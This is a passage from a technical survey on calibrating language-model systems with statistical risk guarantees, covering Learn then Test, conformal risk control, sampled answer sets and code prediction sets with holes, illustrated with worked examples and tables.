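The result is a PAC guarantee, and like the single-threshold rule it requires independent questions. Because the guarantee covers all the accepted settings together, the developer can reuse the calibration data to find the one with the smallest sets. The method can also limit several risks at once, such as missed answers and harmful ones. The p-value for a setting is then the largest of its p-values for the separate risks.

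### What the number and order of settings cost

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which accepts a setting if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings. Each bad setting then has at most a δ/N chance of being accepted, and there are at most N bad settings, so the chance of accepting any bad setting is at most δ.

Fixed-sequence testing checks the settings in an order chosen in advance. It compares each p-value with the full δ and stops at the first one above δ. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if it accepts the earliest bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ regardless of the number of settings.

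The table shows both corrections applied to an invented grid of six settings, with 100 calibration questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The developer expected setting A to be the safest and F the riskiest.

| Setting | Average set size | Misses | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 0.0083) | Fixed sequence from A (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.0003 | accepted | accepted |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0.0078 | accepted | accepted |
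| C | 5 | 2 | 0.0019 | accepted | accepted |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.024 | not accepted | accepted |
| E | 3 | 7 | 0.21 | not accepted | not accepted, testing stops |
| F | 2 | 9 | 0.45 | not accepted | not tested |

Ordinary tuning would choose F, whose observed miss rate is 9%. Bonferroni leads to C, and fixed-sequence testing leads to D, which has smaller sets. But fixed-sequence testing depends on a good order. It would have accepted only A if the developer had placed E second, and nothing if the developer had started with F. Bonferroni gives the same result in any order, as does Holm's method, which refines Bonferroni by relaxing the limit after each acceptance. Here Holm's method also accepts only A, B and C.

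Three thresholds with ten values each make 1,000 settings. With 100 calibration questions and a 10% limit on the miss rate, the Bonferroni correction accepts only settings with no misses, and it can accept none if there are more than 1,882 settings. With 1,000 questions, it allows 64 misses per setting, compared with 84 when only one setting is tested.

When several thresholds interact, there may be no obvious order from safe to risky. Quach and colleagues use Pareto testing, which finds an order using part of the calibration data. It keeps the settings that no other setting beats on both risk and efficiency, then applies fixed-sequence testing to them on the remaining data. Suppose the best of 1,000 settings has a true miss rate of 2%, and the developer uses 50 of the 100 questions to find the order. If this setting comes first, it passes if it has at most one miss in the other 50 questions,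 which has a probability of 74%. Under Bonferroni with all 100 questions, it would pass only with zero misses, which has a probability of 13%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general scheme, in which the testing order follows a graph and each accepted setting's share of δ passes to its neighbours. They used it to calibrate an image classifier over a grid of about a million pairs of thresholds, with 8,000 calibration images and δ = 10%. The chosen pair exceeded a risk limit in 10% of trials, so the correction used almost all of the permitted error.

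The error rate can also be far below δ when the bad settings are clearly bad. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026), which studies language models that generate text in blocks, simulates two settings with risks well below a 5% limit and three with a risk of 7%. With 800 calibration questions, Holm's method accepted a bad setting in 0.03% of 4,000 trials, and the other two corrections never did. On real data, false acceptances stayed within the permitted rate in all 220 combinations of grid, risk limit and calibration size. The highest rate was 9.6% when each setting's risk was estimated from the test half of the data, and 1.4% when it was estimated from all the prompts, which is less noisy.

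### Stopping a model's reasoning early

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and the operator pays for every token. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) describe an arithmetic problem on which a model spent 1,060 tokens. When they interrupted it at intervals and asked for an answer, it gave 99, 99, 112, 119 and then, from 512 tokens on, the correct 109. Stopping there would have halved the cost, but at 256 tokens the answer was still wrong.

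In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use Learn then Test to decide when a model should stop reasoning. They train a small classifier on the model's internal representations to predict whether more reasoning would change the outcome. They then apply fixed-sequence testing to the stopping thresholds, starting with cautious ones and moving to more aggressive ones. This saved up to 60% of reasoning tokens on questions like those used for calibration, and up to 20% on others, without reducing performance. However, their published formula uses the same number for the permitted risk (α) and the permitted chance of error (δ), so a developer who wants these to differ would need to correct it.

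Dong and colleagues use the same test to certify learned stopping rules and fixed token budgets, which cut off reasoning at the same length for every question. The loss is 1 when full reasoning would have answered correctly and the shortened version does not. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the budgets saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rules 22.7%, but neither was better in every combination. With at most 5% of questions lost, the learned rule saved 17.0 percentage points more than the budget for one model on grade-school arithmetic, and 14.3 points less on a multiple-choice benchmark. Since Learn then Test requires no assumption about how the settings relate to one another, an operator can put both kinds of rule into one grid and deploy the passing rule that uses the fewest tokens.

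### When no setting passes

If the procedure accepts no settings, the developer has no certified system. Quach and colleagues then have the system either decline the task or return a trivial answer, such as every option in a classification problem. A system that samples free text has no list of all possible answers to return, so it can only decline.

If no setting passes, there may be too little data. With 1,000 settings, a 10% limit on the miss rate and δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni correction requires at least 94 calibration questions before a setting with no misses can pass, compared with 29 for a single setting. The model may also be too weak. If it produces no correct answer to 15% of questions within the sampling budget, no thresholds can bring the miss rate down to 10%. A developer who then tries new settings on the same calibration questions is running further tests that the original correction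 doesn't cover.

The guarantee treats an empty result as a success, since no bad setting was accepted. If every setting in the grid is bad, the procedure accepts any of them in at most 5% of calibrations, but every system it certifies falls short of the promised coverage. The 5% is a share of all calibrations, including those that certified no system.

### Conformal risk control

The marginal counterpart handles losses that never increase as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, index the settings by a number λ, with larger values giving larger sets. The loss can be graded. If a question has four correct answers and the set contains three of them, the loss might be 0.25. For losses between 0 and 1, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

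(n/(n+1)) · (average calibration loss at λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The condition includes the term 1/(n+1) because the new question might have the maximum loss of 1. For hit-or-miss losses with n = 100 and α = 0.1, the condition allows up to nine misses, exactly as in split conformal prediction. The expected loss on a new question, averaged over calibration sets, is guaranteed to be at most α if the questions are exchangeable and the most cautious setting has a loss of at most α on every question. A system that samples answers can meet the second requirement by including a setting that always declines to answer, if declining counts as no loss.

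The proof compares the chosen setting with an ideal one, the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n+1 questions, including the new one, is at most α.

1. The new question's loss is at most 1, so any λ that satisfies the rule also keeps the average over all n+1 questions within α. The chosen setting is therefore at least as cautious as the ideal one.
2. The ideal setting depends on the n+1 questions but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the ideal setting is at most α.
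3. A more cautious setting never has a higher loss. The expected loss at the chosen setting is therefore also at most α.

Only the third step needs the loss to be monotone, meaning here that it never increases with λ. Without this, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose there are ten equally common types of question, numbered 1 to 10, and eleven settings. Settings 1 to 10 each work only for the question type with the same number, while setting 11 works for every question. With one calibration question (n = 1) and α = 0.5, the rule requires zero loss on that question. It therefore picks the setting for that question's type, and the next question is of a different type nine times in ten. The expected loss is 90%, above the 50% limit.

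The original remedy replaces the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can be wasteful. In the example, the adjusted loss is 1 at every setting from 1 to 9. At setting 10 it is 0 only for questions of type 10, so the rule chooses setting 11 nine times in ten.

### Extensions to losses that rise and fall

The failure occurs only when there are many settings relative to the amount of data. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a case in which all settings but the last have the same high risk p, with independent results. The expected loss is p·(1 − (1−q)^m), where m is the number of bad settings and q is the chance that any one of them passes. With nine calibration questions, p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, q is about 2%. Ten bad settings give an expected loss of 9%, within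 the 20% limit, but a hundred give 43%. With 99 calibration questions, q is less than one in a hundred million.

For any bounded loss on a grid of m settings, they prove that the unmodified rule exceeds α by at most

D = √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2·√(2n·ln(2m)) ).

A developer can therefore calibrate at α − D, provided the questions are independent and the last setting's true risk is at most α − D. With 100 settings, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 1.8 points for 10,000. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that no faster rate of decrease is possible for this selection rule.

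In an object detection experiment with a 33% risk limit, the unmodified rule's mean risk was close to the limit, but its risk exceeded the limit in about 48% of random splits, which a marginal guarantee permits. The corrected rule's risk exceeded the limit in about 1% of splits, but the average set grew from 5.1 objects to 8.7. The formal guarantee probably did not apply, because with 2,500 images and 200 settings it requires the last setting to have a risk of at most 29%, and the measured risk was about 32%.

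For hit-or-miss losses, Learn then Test can provide the same marginal guarantee while allowing more misses. With 1,000 questions, 100 settings and a marginal limit of 10%, the correction D leaves a nominal level of 4.4%, and a setting may have at most 42 misses. Learn then Test with Bonferroni, a risk limit of 9% and δ = 0.01 allows 57. Its PAC guarantee implies a marginal miss rate of at most 9.9%, provided the system declines when no setting passes. Learn then Test allows more misses here, even though its guarantee is nominally stronger, because it uses the exact binomial distribution, whereas D comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

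*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) also allows several parameters, but it relies on stability, meaning that adding or removing one question changes the loss at the selected setting only slightly on average. If β bounds this change relative to a reference method that keeps the risk at α − β on all n+1 questions, the expected loss is at most α. One application is selective answering, where the system gives one answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise declines. Raising the confidence threshold can increase the error rate among answered questions, because it can remove correct answers and leave a wrong one. Here β depends on how far the threshold moves when one question is removed, and Angelopoulos suggests estimating β by resampling the data. An estimated β does not give the finite-sample guarantee that a proven bound would.

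*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds for systems that apply several filters to a model's output, following an order of priority that the user chooses. It controls all the risks through exchangeability, without multiple testing. On helpfulness and safety data, it kept three risks close to their limits. The method requires the filters to be applied in sequence and does not cover arbitrary combinations of settings.

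### PAC guarantees for monotone losses

Monotonicity also makes the PAC guarantee easier to obtain. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ, valid with probability 1−δ for that λ alone. They then choose the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and every larger one.

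Testing several settings requires no correction for their number, because an error can occur only if the bound is too low at one particular setting. Suppose the true risk falls continuously as λ grows, and let λ* be the point where it reaches α. The chosen setting is too risky only if it is smaller than λ*. The rule allows such a choice only if the bound is below α at every larger value, including λ*. Since the true risk at λ* equals α, the bound there would have to be below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ. The same argument applies to fixed-sequence testing that starts at the most cautious setting and works downwards.

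For hit-or-miss losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which reduces to the rule for a single threshold. Their method is most useful for graded losses. In their example of classifying brain scans, the loss is 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for missing a normal result. For such losses they recommend a bound that adapts to the variance, because the binomial distribution no longer applies exactly.

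### When the algorithm decides the guarantee

A developer with one monotone threshold can choose either guarantee. For three interacting thresholds, Learn then Test was for several years the main tool with a finite-sample guarantee, so developers who used it got a PAC guarantee and larger sets even when their users cared only about average performance. Conversely, a developer with a graded monotone loss may choose conformal risk control because it is simple and needs only a small correction, even if the client will receive one fixed system and needs to know how that system will perform.

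*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), for example, replaces an earlier PAC method with Learn then Test because the earlier method required nested sets, which ruled out some useful partial programs. The earlier method also handled only one correct program per task. Both methods give a PAC guarantee, and the comparison between them doesn't depend on whether a programmer needs one.

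Developers can sometimes regain the choice between marginal and PAC guarantees by changing the design. For instance, Quach and colleagues' system could fix its quality cut-off and duplicate filter on separate data and calibrate only the stopping rule. Stopping later keeps every answer already in the set, so the sets are nested and the loss is monotone. If declining to answer is the most cautious setting, both guarantees are available. This design requires extra data and gives up any improvement from tuning all three thresholds together.

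## Sets built by sampling answers

A multiple-choice system can score every option and return those at or below the threshold. A system that answers in free text has too many possible answers to score them all, so it samples answers from the model and builds the set from those. The set covers the question only if at least one sampled answer is correct. Many different strings can express the same right answer, so "correct" also has to be defined.

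### Admissibility checks

An answer is admissible if it passes a stated check. Quach and colleagues used a different check for each task. An answer to a trivia question had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation. A news summary had to score at least 0.35 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary. For a chest X-ray report, a separate model assigned 14 labels to the generated report and to the radiologist's, and all 14 had to match.

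The guarantee applies only to acceptability as judged by the check. If the check is stricter than the true standard, so that every answer it accepts is also acceptable by that standard, a system calibrated with it still meets its coverage target by the true standard. However, the stricter check makes the sets larger or the target unreachable. A lenient check doesn't ensure coverage by the true standard. For example, a check based on word overlap with a reference can accept a summary that contains a false statement. Quach and colleagues regard the judgement of real users as the most reliable check, but collecting it is often expensive.

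### Conformal language modeling

Quach and colleagues' method, conformal language modeling, builds a set for each question as follows:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality, measured by the model's own length-adjusted probability for it, is below a cut-off, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Compute a confidence score for the whole set. If it has reached the stopping threshold, return the set.
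4. If not, draw again, up to the sampling budget.

Suppose every draw had a known 30% chance of being admissible, independently of the others. Six draws would then include an admissible answer 88% of the time and seven draws 92% of the time, so a system aiming for 90% coverage could always stop after seven. In practice the chance is unknown and differs between questions, so the method uses a confidence score. Quach and colleagues tried three scores: the number of draws, the quality of the best answer in the set, and the sum of the qualities.

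They calibrate the three settings with Learn then Test. Among the combinations of settings that pass, they choose the one that best balances small sets against few draws after the first admissible answer. This gives a PAC guarantee, but it requires independent questions, so it does not extend to successive turns of a conversation.

The 2023 experiments used models that are now very old: a small GPT-2 decoder attached to an image encoder for the X-ray reports, T5-XL for the summaries and LLaMA-13B for the trivia questions. The sampling budget was 20 answers and δ was 0.05. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate often matched the permitted rate and never exceeded it. This average supports a marginal guarantee but does not test the PAC guarantee. On the trivia questions, stopping by best quality or by summed quality gave sets less than half as large as those from stopping after a fixed number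 of draws, averaged over the targets the system could reach.

*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on trivia questions with Llama-2-7B. At a 75% coverage target, the method covered 76.5% of questions with an average of 2.26 answers per set. Returning the first few answers for every question required 5.32 answers to reach the same coverage. At a 68% target, the method's average set had 1.30 answers. COPU's own method covered 74.5% at the 75% target with only 1.47 answers, but the comparison is unfair because COPU adds the true answer to the candidates when sampling misses it, which no system can do when the answer is unknown.

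Calibration also requires someone or something to judge the sampled answers to every calibration question, and reducing the number of these checks matters most when a human expert does them. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, reduce it by starting from a full set of samples and pruning it with one filter after another. They calibrate each filter separately, for the cases in which an admissible answer has survived so far, and multiply the survival rates. If each of three steps keeps an admissible answer 96.6% of the time, one survives all three about 90% of the time.

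### When no sample is admissible

If none of the sampled answers is admissible, no quality score or threshold can produce a set that covers the question. If this happens for a fraction f of questions at the chosen sampling budget, the miss rate is at least f for every selection rule and calibration set.

If f is 12%, realised coverage is at most 88% for every calibration set. The average over calibration sets is therefore also at most 88%, so a marginal guarantee of 90% is impossible. A PAC guarantee of 90% is impossible too, because no calibration set gives 90% coverage. Collecting more calibration questions would make the estimate of f more precise but would not raise the 88% limit.

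In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured f for several budgets and checks on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The similarity checks score how close an answer is in meaning to the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The entailment check uses another model to test whether the answer or the reference implies the other, with no contradiction between them.

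| Check | 5 answers | 10 answers | 15 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Similarity of 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Similarity of 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The model can't reach 90% coverage with the entailment check, even with 20 answers per question, but it could support a 99% target with a similarity threshold of 0.5. Readers can therefore learn little from a coverage figure for free-text answers unless they know which check was used.

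Extra draws help less and less. Going from five answers to 20 cut the failure rate only from 17.8% to 10.7%, because the model almost never produces an admissible answer to some questions. If every question had the same chance of an admissible draw, the rate would have fallen to 0.1%. Using a stronger model helped more than extra draws did, as the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model failed on 6.9% of questions with just five answers.

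Some earlier methods avoided the problem by discarding calibration questions without an admissible sample, which leaves questions that are easier than the ones users will ask. If 12% of questions have no admissible sample and the developer calibrates the filter to lose all admissible answers for 10% of the rest, overall coverage is 0.88 × 0.9, or about 79%, although the calibration data appear to support 90%.

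### The minimum feasible risk

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep the failed questions and use them to estimate the lowest miss rate that a system can promise. For n calibration questions, their minimum risk level is

(number of failed questions) / (n+1).

If the target is at or above this level, they calibrate a single confidence threshold by the rule

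(number of misses + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The published minimum level is slightly too low for the selection rule. Even a threshold that returns every sample misses all the failed questions, so the rule can be satisfied only if α is at least (number of failed questions + 1)/(n+1). This should be the minimum level. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration questions fail and the target miss rate is 10%. The published minimum is 10/101, or 9.9%, so the target appears feasible. But the selection rule requires at least 11/101, or 10.9%, so no threshold satisfies it at 10%.

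Li and colleagues make the slip in their derivation, where they replace the unknown outcome of the new question with its worst value, 1, but leave this term out of the final formula. This made little difference to their experiments, because with 2,000 calibration questions per dataset the missing term was 0.05 percentage points. With 100 questions it would be 1 percentage point. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) give failed questions an infinite score and apply ordinary split conformal prediction. They repeat the formula without the extra 1, which their threshold also needs.

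Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, including medical and financial questions. They drew 20 answers per question and averaged results over 100 random splits. Coverage usually fell short of its target when the permitted miss rate was below the minimum risk level, and closely followed or exceeded the target when it was above that level. They report set sizes only as curves, which show that sets shrink as the permitted miss rate rises and are generally larger for stricter checks. Merging answers with nearly the same meaning made the sets smaller.

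Even the corrected level is estimated from one calibration set, so an infeasible target can look feasible. If the true failure rate is 12%, a set of 100 calibration questions has nine or fewer failures 23% of the time. The marginal rule then finds a threshold for a 90% target, but the resulting system covers at most 88% of questions. With 1,000 calibration questions, this happens about 2% of the time. The marginal guarantee holds only if the system declines to answer whenever the rule has no solution and the average counts those refusals as zero loss, so it doesn't hold for the deployed systems alone.

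A PAC version needs no new method, because there is only one threshold. The developer counts failed questions as misses and applies the binomial rule. For a 90% target with 1,000 calibration questions and δ = 0.05, this allows 84 misses, compared with 99 under the marginal rule. If 90 questions fail, the lowest miss rate the developer can promise is 9.1% under a marginal guarantee and 10.6% under a PAC guarantee, so the 90% target is feasible only under the marginal guarantee.

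When both guarantees are feasible, sampling failures count toward the total number of misses each one permits. If sampling fails on 70 questions, the filter may lose another 29 under the marginal rule but only 14 under the PAC rule. The PAC rule therefore leaves about half as much room for filtering, although it permits only 15% fewer misses in total.

### A marginal guarantee called "learn-then-test"

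Li and colleagues call their calibration learn-then-test, which is a method that gives a PAC guarantee. Their theorem instead gives a marginal guarantee that the expected loss on a new question is at most α if the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable. It has no δ and no separate probability over calibration sets. Their selection rule, with its extra 1/(n+1), is the one used in conformal risk control.

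The confusion comes from two meanings of "test". In the original method, the developer runs a statistical test on each candidate setting. Li and colleagues use the word for applying a calibrated threshold at test time, which almost any split conformal method does.

A reader can usually tell from the theorem whether a guarantee is marginal or PAC, whatever the method is called. Unlike a marginal theorem, a PAC theorem contains a δ, often in the words "with probability at least 1−δ". If a method has several stages, the reader has to check each one, because a δ in the first stage does not make the whole guarantee PAC.

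### Sampling risk and selection risk

A set can miss because sampling produced no admissible answer or because the filter removed every admissible answer that sampling had produced. If s is the share of successfully sampled questions on which the filter does this, the overall miss rate is

f + (1−f) · s.

With f and s both at 5%, the total is 9.75%.

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) sets a separate limit for each risk. It computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on f for every sampling budget up to a maximum, then chooses the smallest budget whose bound is within the limit. If no budget meets the limit, the system abstains. This stage has a PAC guarantee, and it needs no correction for trying several budgets because an extra draw cannot turn a success into a failure.

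For the filter, they apply conformal risk control to only the calibration questions that have an admissible answer within the chosen budget. They then state a PAC guarantee that the combined miss rate is at most a + b − ab with probability at least 1−δ, where a is the limit for sampling and b is the limit for selection. This does not follow from the guarantees for the two stages, because conformal risk control limits the filter's miss rate only on average, and a single calibration set can easily lead to a rate above b. In that case, the combined limit holds only if the sampling stage's miss rate happens to be far enough below a.

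Their results on TriviaQA illustrate the problem. With limits of 5% for sampling and 40% for selection, the combined limit is 43.0%. OpenChat-3.5 had a mean miss rate of 42.3%, with a reported spread of 2.1 points. If that spread is a standard deviation across splits, roughly a third of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the variation comes from finite test sets. Using a binomial bound for the filter as well, and dividing δ between the stages, would repair the guarantee.

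*MiRD* uses the same division for a marginal guarantee. Its estimate of the sampling risk for n calibration questions is

(number of failed questions + 1) / (n+1),

which includes the term missing from the minimum risk level two months earlier. Averaged over calibration sets, this estimate is at least f. For the filter, Hu and colleagues score the reference answer to every calibration question, including those that failed, and take the usual conformal threshold at a selection limit b. The overall miss rate is then at most b + (1−b) · F, where F is the average of the sampling estimate.

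The experiments covered eight models and three question sets, with 500 random splits. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five answers and a similarity threshold of 0.6, the average failure rate was 4.86% and the average estimate was 4.91%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the calibration and test halves have the same average failure rate over many random splits, and the formula adds a little to the calibration rate. Hu and colleagues found their estimate tighter than a Clopper–Pearson bound, which for these data would be about 5.4% at δ = 0.05. That bound is about half a point higher because it applies to the system at hand, while their estimate applies to an average over calibrations.

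The proof for the filter relies on an unusual assumption, that the scores of reference answers to all calibration questions are exchangeable with the score of the best admissible sample for a new question that sampling has answered successfully. This does not follow from exchangeable questions, so Hu and colleagues assume it separately. They also give a simpler argument for the score in their experiments, which is one minus the share of draws that agree with an answer. A question that sampling failed to answer then has the maximum score of 1. Including these scores can only raise the threshold compared with using only the questions it answered successfully, so the sets can only grow.

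The same observation shows that the overall bound is looser than necessary. Giving failed questions the maximum score counts them as misses from the start. The ordinary ranking proof then limits the total miss rate to b, as long as the threshold stays below 1. In the example above, with b = 10%, *MiRD* bounds the miss rate at 14.4%, but the same threshold guarantees at most 10%, because far fewer than 10% of the 4,000 calibration questions fail. The division still helps a developer see whether to improve the sampling or the filter.

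Hu and colleagues report set sizes only in figures. Their sets were larger than those of a method that discards failed questions, and set size differed more between hard and easy questions. They counted a question as hard if the model's top-ranked answer was wrong.

### The matchability ceiling

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, defines matchability, π, as the share of questions with an admissible sample, which is 1−f in the notation above. Coverage cannot exceed π. The method, CAELUM, prompts the model to restate each question in five ways, draws ten answers to each version and groups the 50 answers by meaning. A prediction set is a selection of these groups, so its size is the number of distinct answers it contains.

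The table shows five of the 18 combinations of model and dataset in the main experiment, all with a 90% coverage target.

| Model | Dataset | Matchability | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| Ministral-3-8B | AmbigQA | 73.3% | 73.3% | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |
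| Gemma-4-E4B | SimpleQA | 20.7% | 20.7% | 1.66 |

In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage equalled matchability, so the filter removed no correct answer that sampling had found. Coverage reached 90% in only two combinations. The sets were small even where coverage was very poor. On SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, the Gemma model's sets had fewer than two distinct answers on average, and four out of five contained no correct answer. A small set can therefore mean the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Matchability, pooled over the datasets, rose only moderately with model size, from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B.

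Azizi proves two coverage results. If the developer calibrates only on matched questions, coverage is at least 1−α among new questions that are also matched. This is of limited use to someone with a new question, since nobody knows in advance whether it is matched. The second result therefore uses a classifier that predicts matchability from the question alone, before the model has answered. If ρ is the share of unmatched questions among those the classifier approves, coverage on approved questions satisfies

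1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper limit holds because the system cannot cover an unmatched question. The lower limit holds because the ordinary conformal argument allows a share α of misses, and in the worst case all the unmatched questions are additional misses. If α = 0.1 and the share of unmatched questions is ρ = 0.2, coverage is between 70% and 80%. Both results are for marginal coverage.

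Across 78 evaluations, coverage averaged 74% on approved questions and 65% on all questions. The classifier selected easier questions, but average coverage on them still fell short of the promised 90%. Leaving questions out raised the average without covering any additional ones.

### Adding an "everything else" label

A system can reach any coverage target if its sets may include a label that stands for every answer it has not sampled. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds such a label and proves a marginal coverage guarantee for the resulting sets. A set with the label counts as covering the question even when no sampled answer is correct, so the paper's method, CPQ, is designed to use the label as rarely as possible.

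CPQ estimates the probability that the next draw gives an unseen answer with the Good–Turing formula, which divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of draws. If 6 of 20 draws are answers that appear only once, the estimate is 30%. To estimate how much another draw would reduce this probability, CPQ divides twice the number of answers seen exactly twice by the square of the number of draws. It stops sampling when the expected reduction becomes too small and uses the saved draws on questions where they help more.

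On 300 grade-school arithmetic problems with a 95% target, CPQ needed the label in 16% of sets. Its 95% coverage therefore consisted of about 79% of problems where the set contained the correct answer and no label, and 16% where the label allowed for a different answer. Noorani and colleagues also added the label to two earlier methods and matched the average number of draws. Conformal language modeling then needed the label in 70% of sets, and the sequential filtering method in 61%.

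The Good–Turing estimate measures how likely the model is to give a new answer on the next draw, which doesn't show whether any answer so far is correct. If all 20 draws give the same wrong answer, the estimate is zero. Calibration still maintains the coverage guarantee, but the system has to use the label on many questions it could have answered. In Azizi's comparison on 29 combinations of model and dataset, with 50 draws per question and a 90% target, CPQ's calibration step used the label for 85% of questions. A detector trained to recognise missing answers used it for 46% and still reached 92% coverage. Of the questions the detector flagged, 57% had no correct answer among the samples.

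## Partial programs and filtered claims as uncertainty sets

A text with gaps can represent answers that the model never produced, which a list of sampled answers cannot do. The line `print(??)`, where `??` marks a hole, stands for every program that prints something. The sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for every more specific account that implies it, whichever farm or town it names. Each text represents a set, and the system has covered the question if that set includes a correct program or a true account.

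Removing more code or more claims makes the set larger. A program that is just one hole, or an answer that makes no claims, always covers the correct answer. These sets can therefore reach any coverage target, unlike sets of sampled answers, but a high target can leave the user with very little text.

### Programs with holes

In *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023) start from the model's most likely program and replace its uncertain parts with holes. In one example, the correct database query joins three tables, but the model's query joins only two. Putting two holes in the join clause is enough to make the correct query one of the possible completions.

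The holes must follow the structure of the program's abstract syntax tree, which breaks code into nested units such as statements, function calls and variables. In `print([1,2,3])`, the method can remove the contents of the list or the whole list, but not the contents and only the closing bracket, because the remaining code would be hard to read. A limit on the number of holes, typically one to three, keeps the result simple.

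The method works as follows:

1. Give each leaf of the tree an uncertainty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61.
2. Fix a list of thresholds. For each one, find the holes that remove the fewest nodes of the tree while keeping the total uncertainty of the remaining code at or below the threshold.
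3. Count the misses on the calibration tasks at each threshold. A task is a miss if any remaining node is absent from the correct program.
4. Deploy the highest threshold at which the number of misses is within the binomial limit for the chosen α and δ.

A higher threshold keeps more code here, so lower thresholds are more cautious. The result is a PAC guarantee that the partial program includes the correct program.

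Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on database queries written by PICARD, a system based on the T5 language model, and on Python code written by OpenAI's Codex. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, the method removed about 45% of the nodes from the queries and 55% from the Python code. A simpler method that deleted the least likely node at each step removed about 55% and 65%, respectively.

These are large cuts for a modest gain in coverage. PICARD's most likely query was already correct about 70% of the time, so the method had to reduce the miss rate from 30% to 15%. It removed so much code because the model's probabilities only roughly indicate where the errors are, and many correct parts look as uncertain as wrong ones. Returning several of the model's most likely programs in full, instead of removing code, improved coverage only slightly.

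### The nesting condition

The binomial rule for a single threshold works only if a more cautious threshold never turns a covered task into a miss. Khakhar and colleagues ensure this by requiring the partial programs to be nested, so that any node removed at one threshold stays removed at every lower one. They choose the holes for all thresholds together, minimising the total number of removed nodes under this condition. (Their printed constraint has the order of the thresholds reversed.)

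Nesting can force the method to remove more code than necessary. Suppose the limit is one hole, and the program is a function call with nine nodes. The first argument has two nodes and an uncertainty of 1.0, and the second has five nodes and an uncertainty of 1.5. The other two nodes have no uncertainty.

At a threshold of 1.5, the smallest sufficient hole replaces the first argument. At a threshold of 1.0, the hole has to remove an uncertainty of at least 1.5, so the smallest one replaces the second argument and leaves the first as the model wrote it. If the model got only the first argument wrong, the system covers the task at 1.5 but not at 1.0, even though the lower threshold is supposed to be safer.

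The nesting condition rules out this pair of holes. If the method removes the first argument at the higher threshold, its single hole at the lower threshold must contain both arguments, which removes all nine nodes. The best nested solution removes the second argument at both thresholds, so it loses five nodes at the higher threshold, where two would have been enough.

### Dropping the condition and accepting several programs

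RisCoSet, the method of Xu and colleagues, solves a separate problem for each threshold, and code removed at one threshold can return at a lower one. Because coverage can then either rise or fall as the threshold increases, they calibrate the threshold with Learn then Test.

RisCoSet also changes what counts as a correct program. Khakhar and colleagues compare each partial program with one reference solution, although a task can have several correct solutions, such as adding up a list with a built-in function or with a loop. For every calibration task, RisCoSet draws 20 more programs from the model and runs them on the task's test suite. A partial program covers the task if filling its holes can produce at least one of the programs that passed. The extra sampling and testing happen only during calibration.

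Xu and colleagues tested the open models DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.1-70B on Python problems from HumanEval (164 problems), a cleaned version of MBPP (nearly 500) and the introductory part of APPS (1,000). They set δ to 0.1, allowed one hole and averaged the results over 100 random splits. At α = 0.15, RisCoSet reduced node removal by 24.5% on MBPP and 20.3% on APPS compared with the best competing method. They do not specify whether these figures are relative reductions or percentage points.

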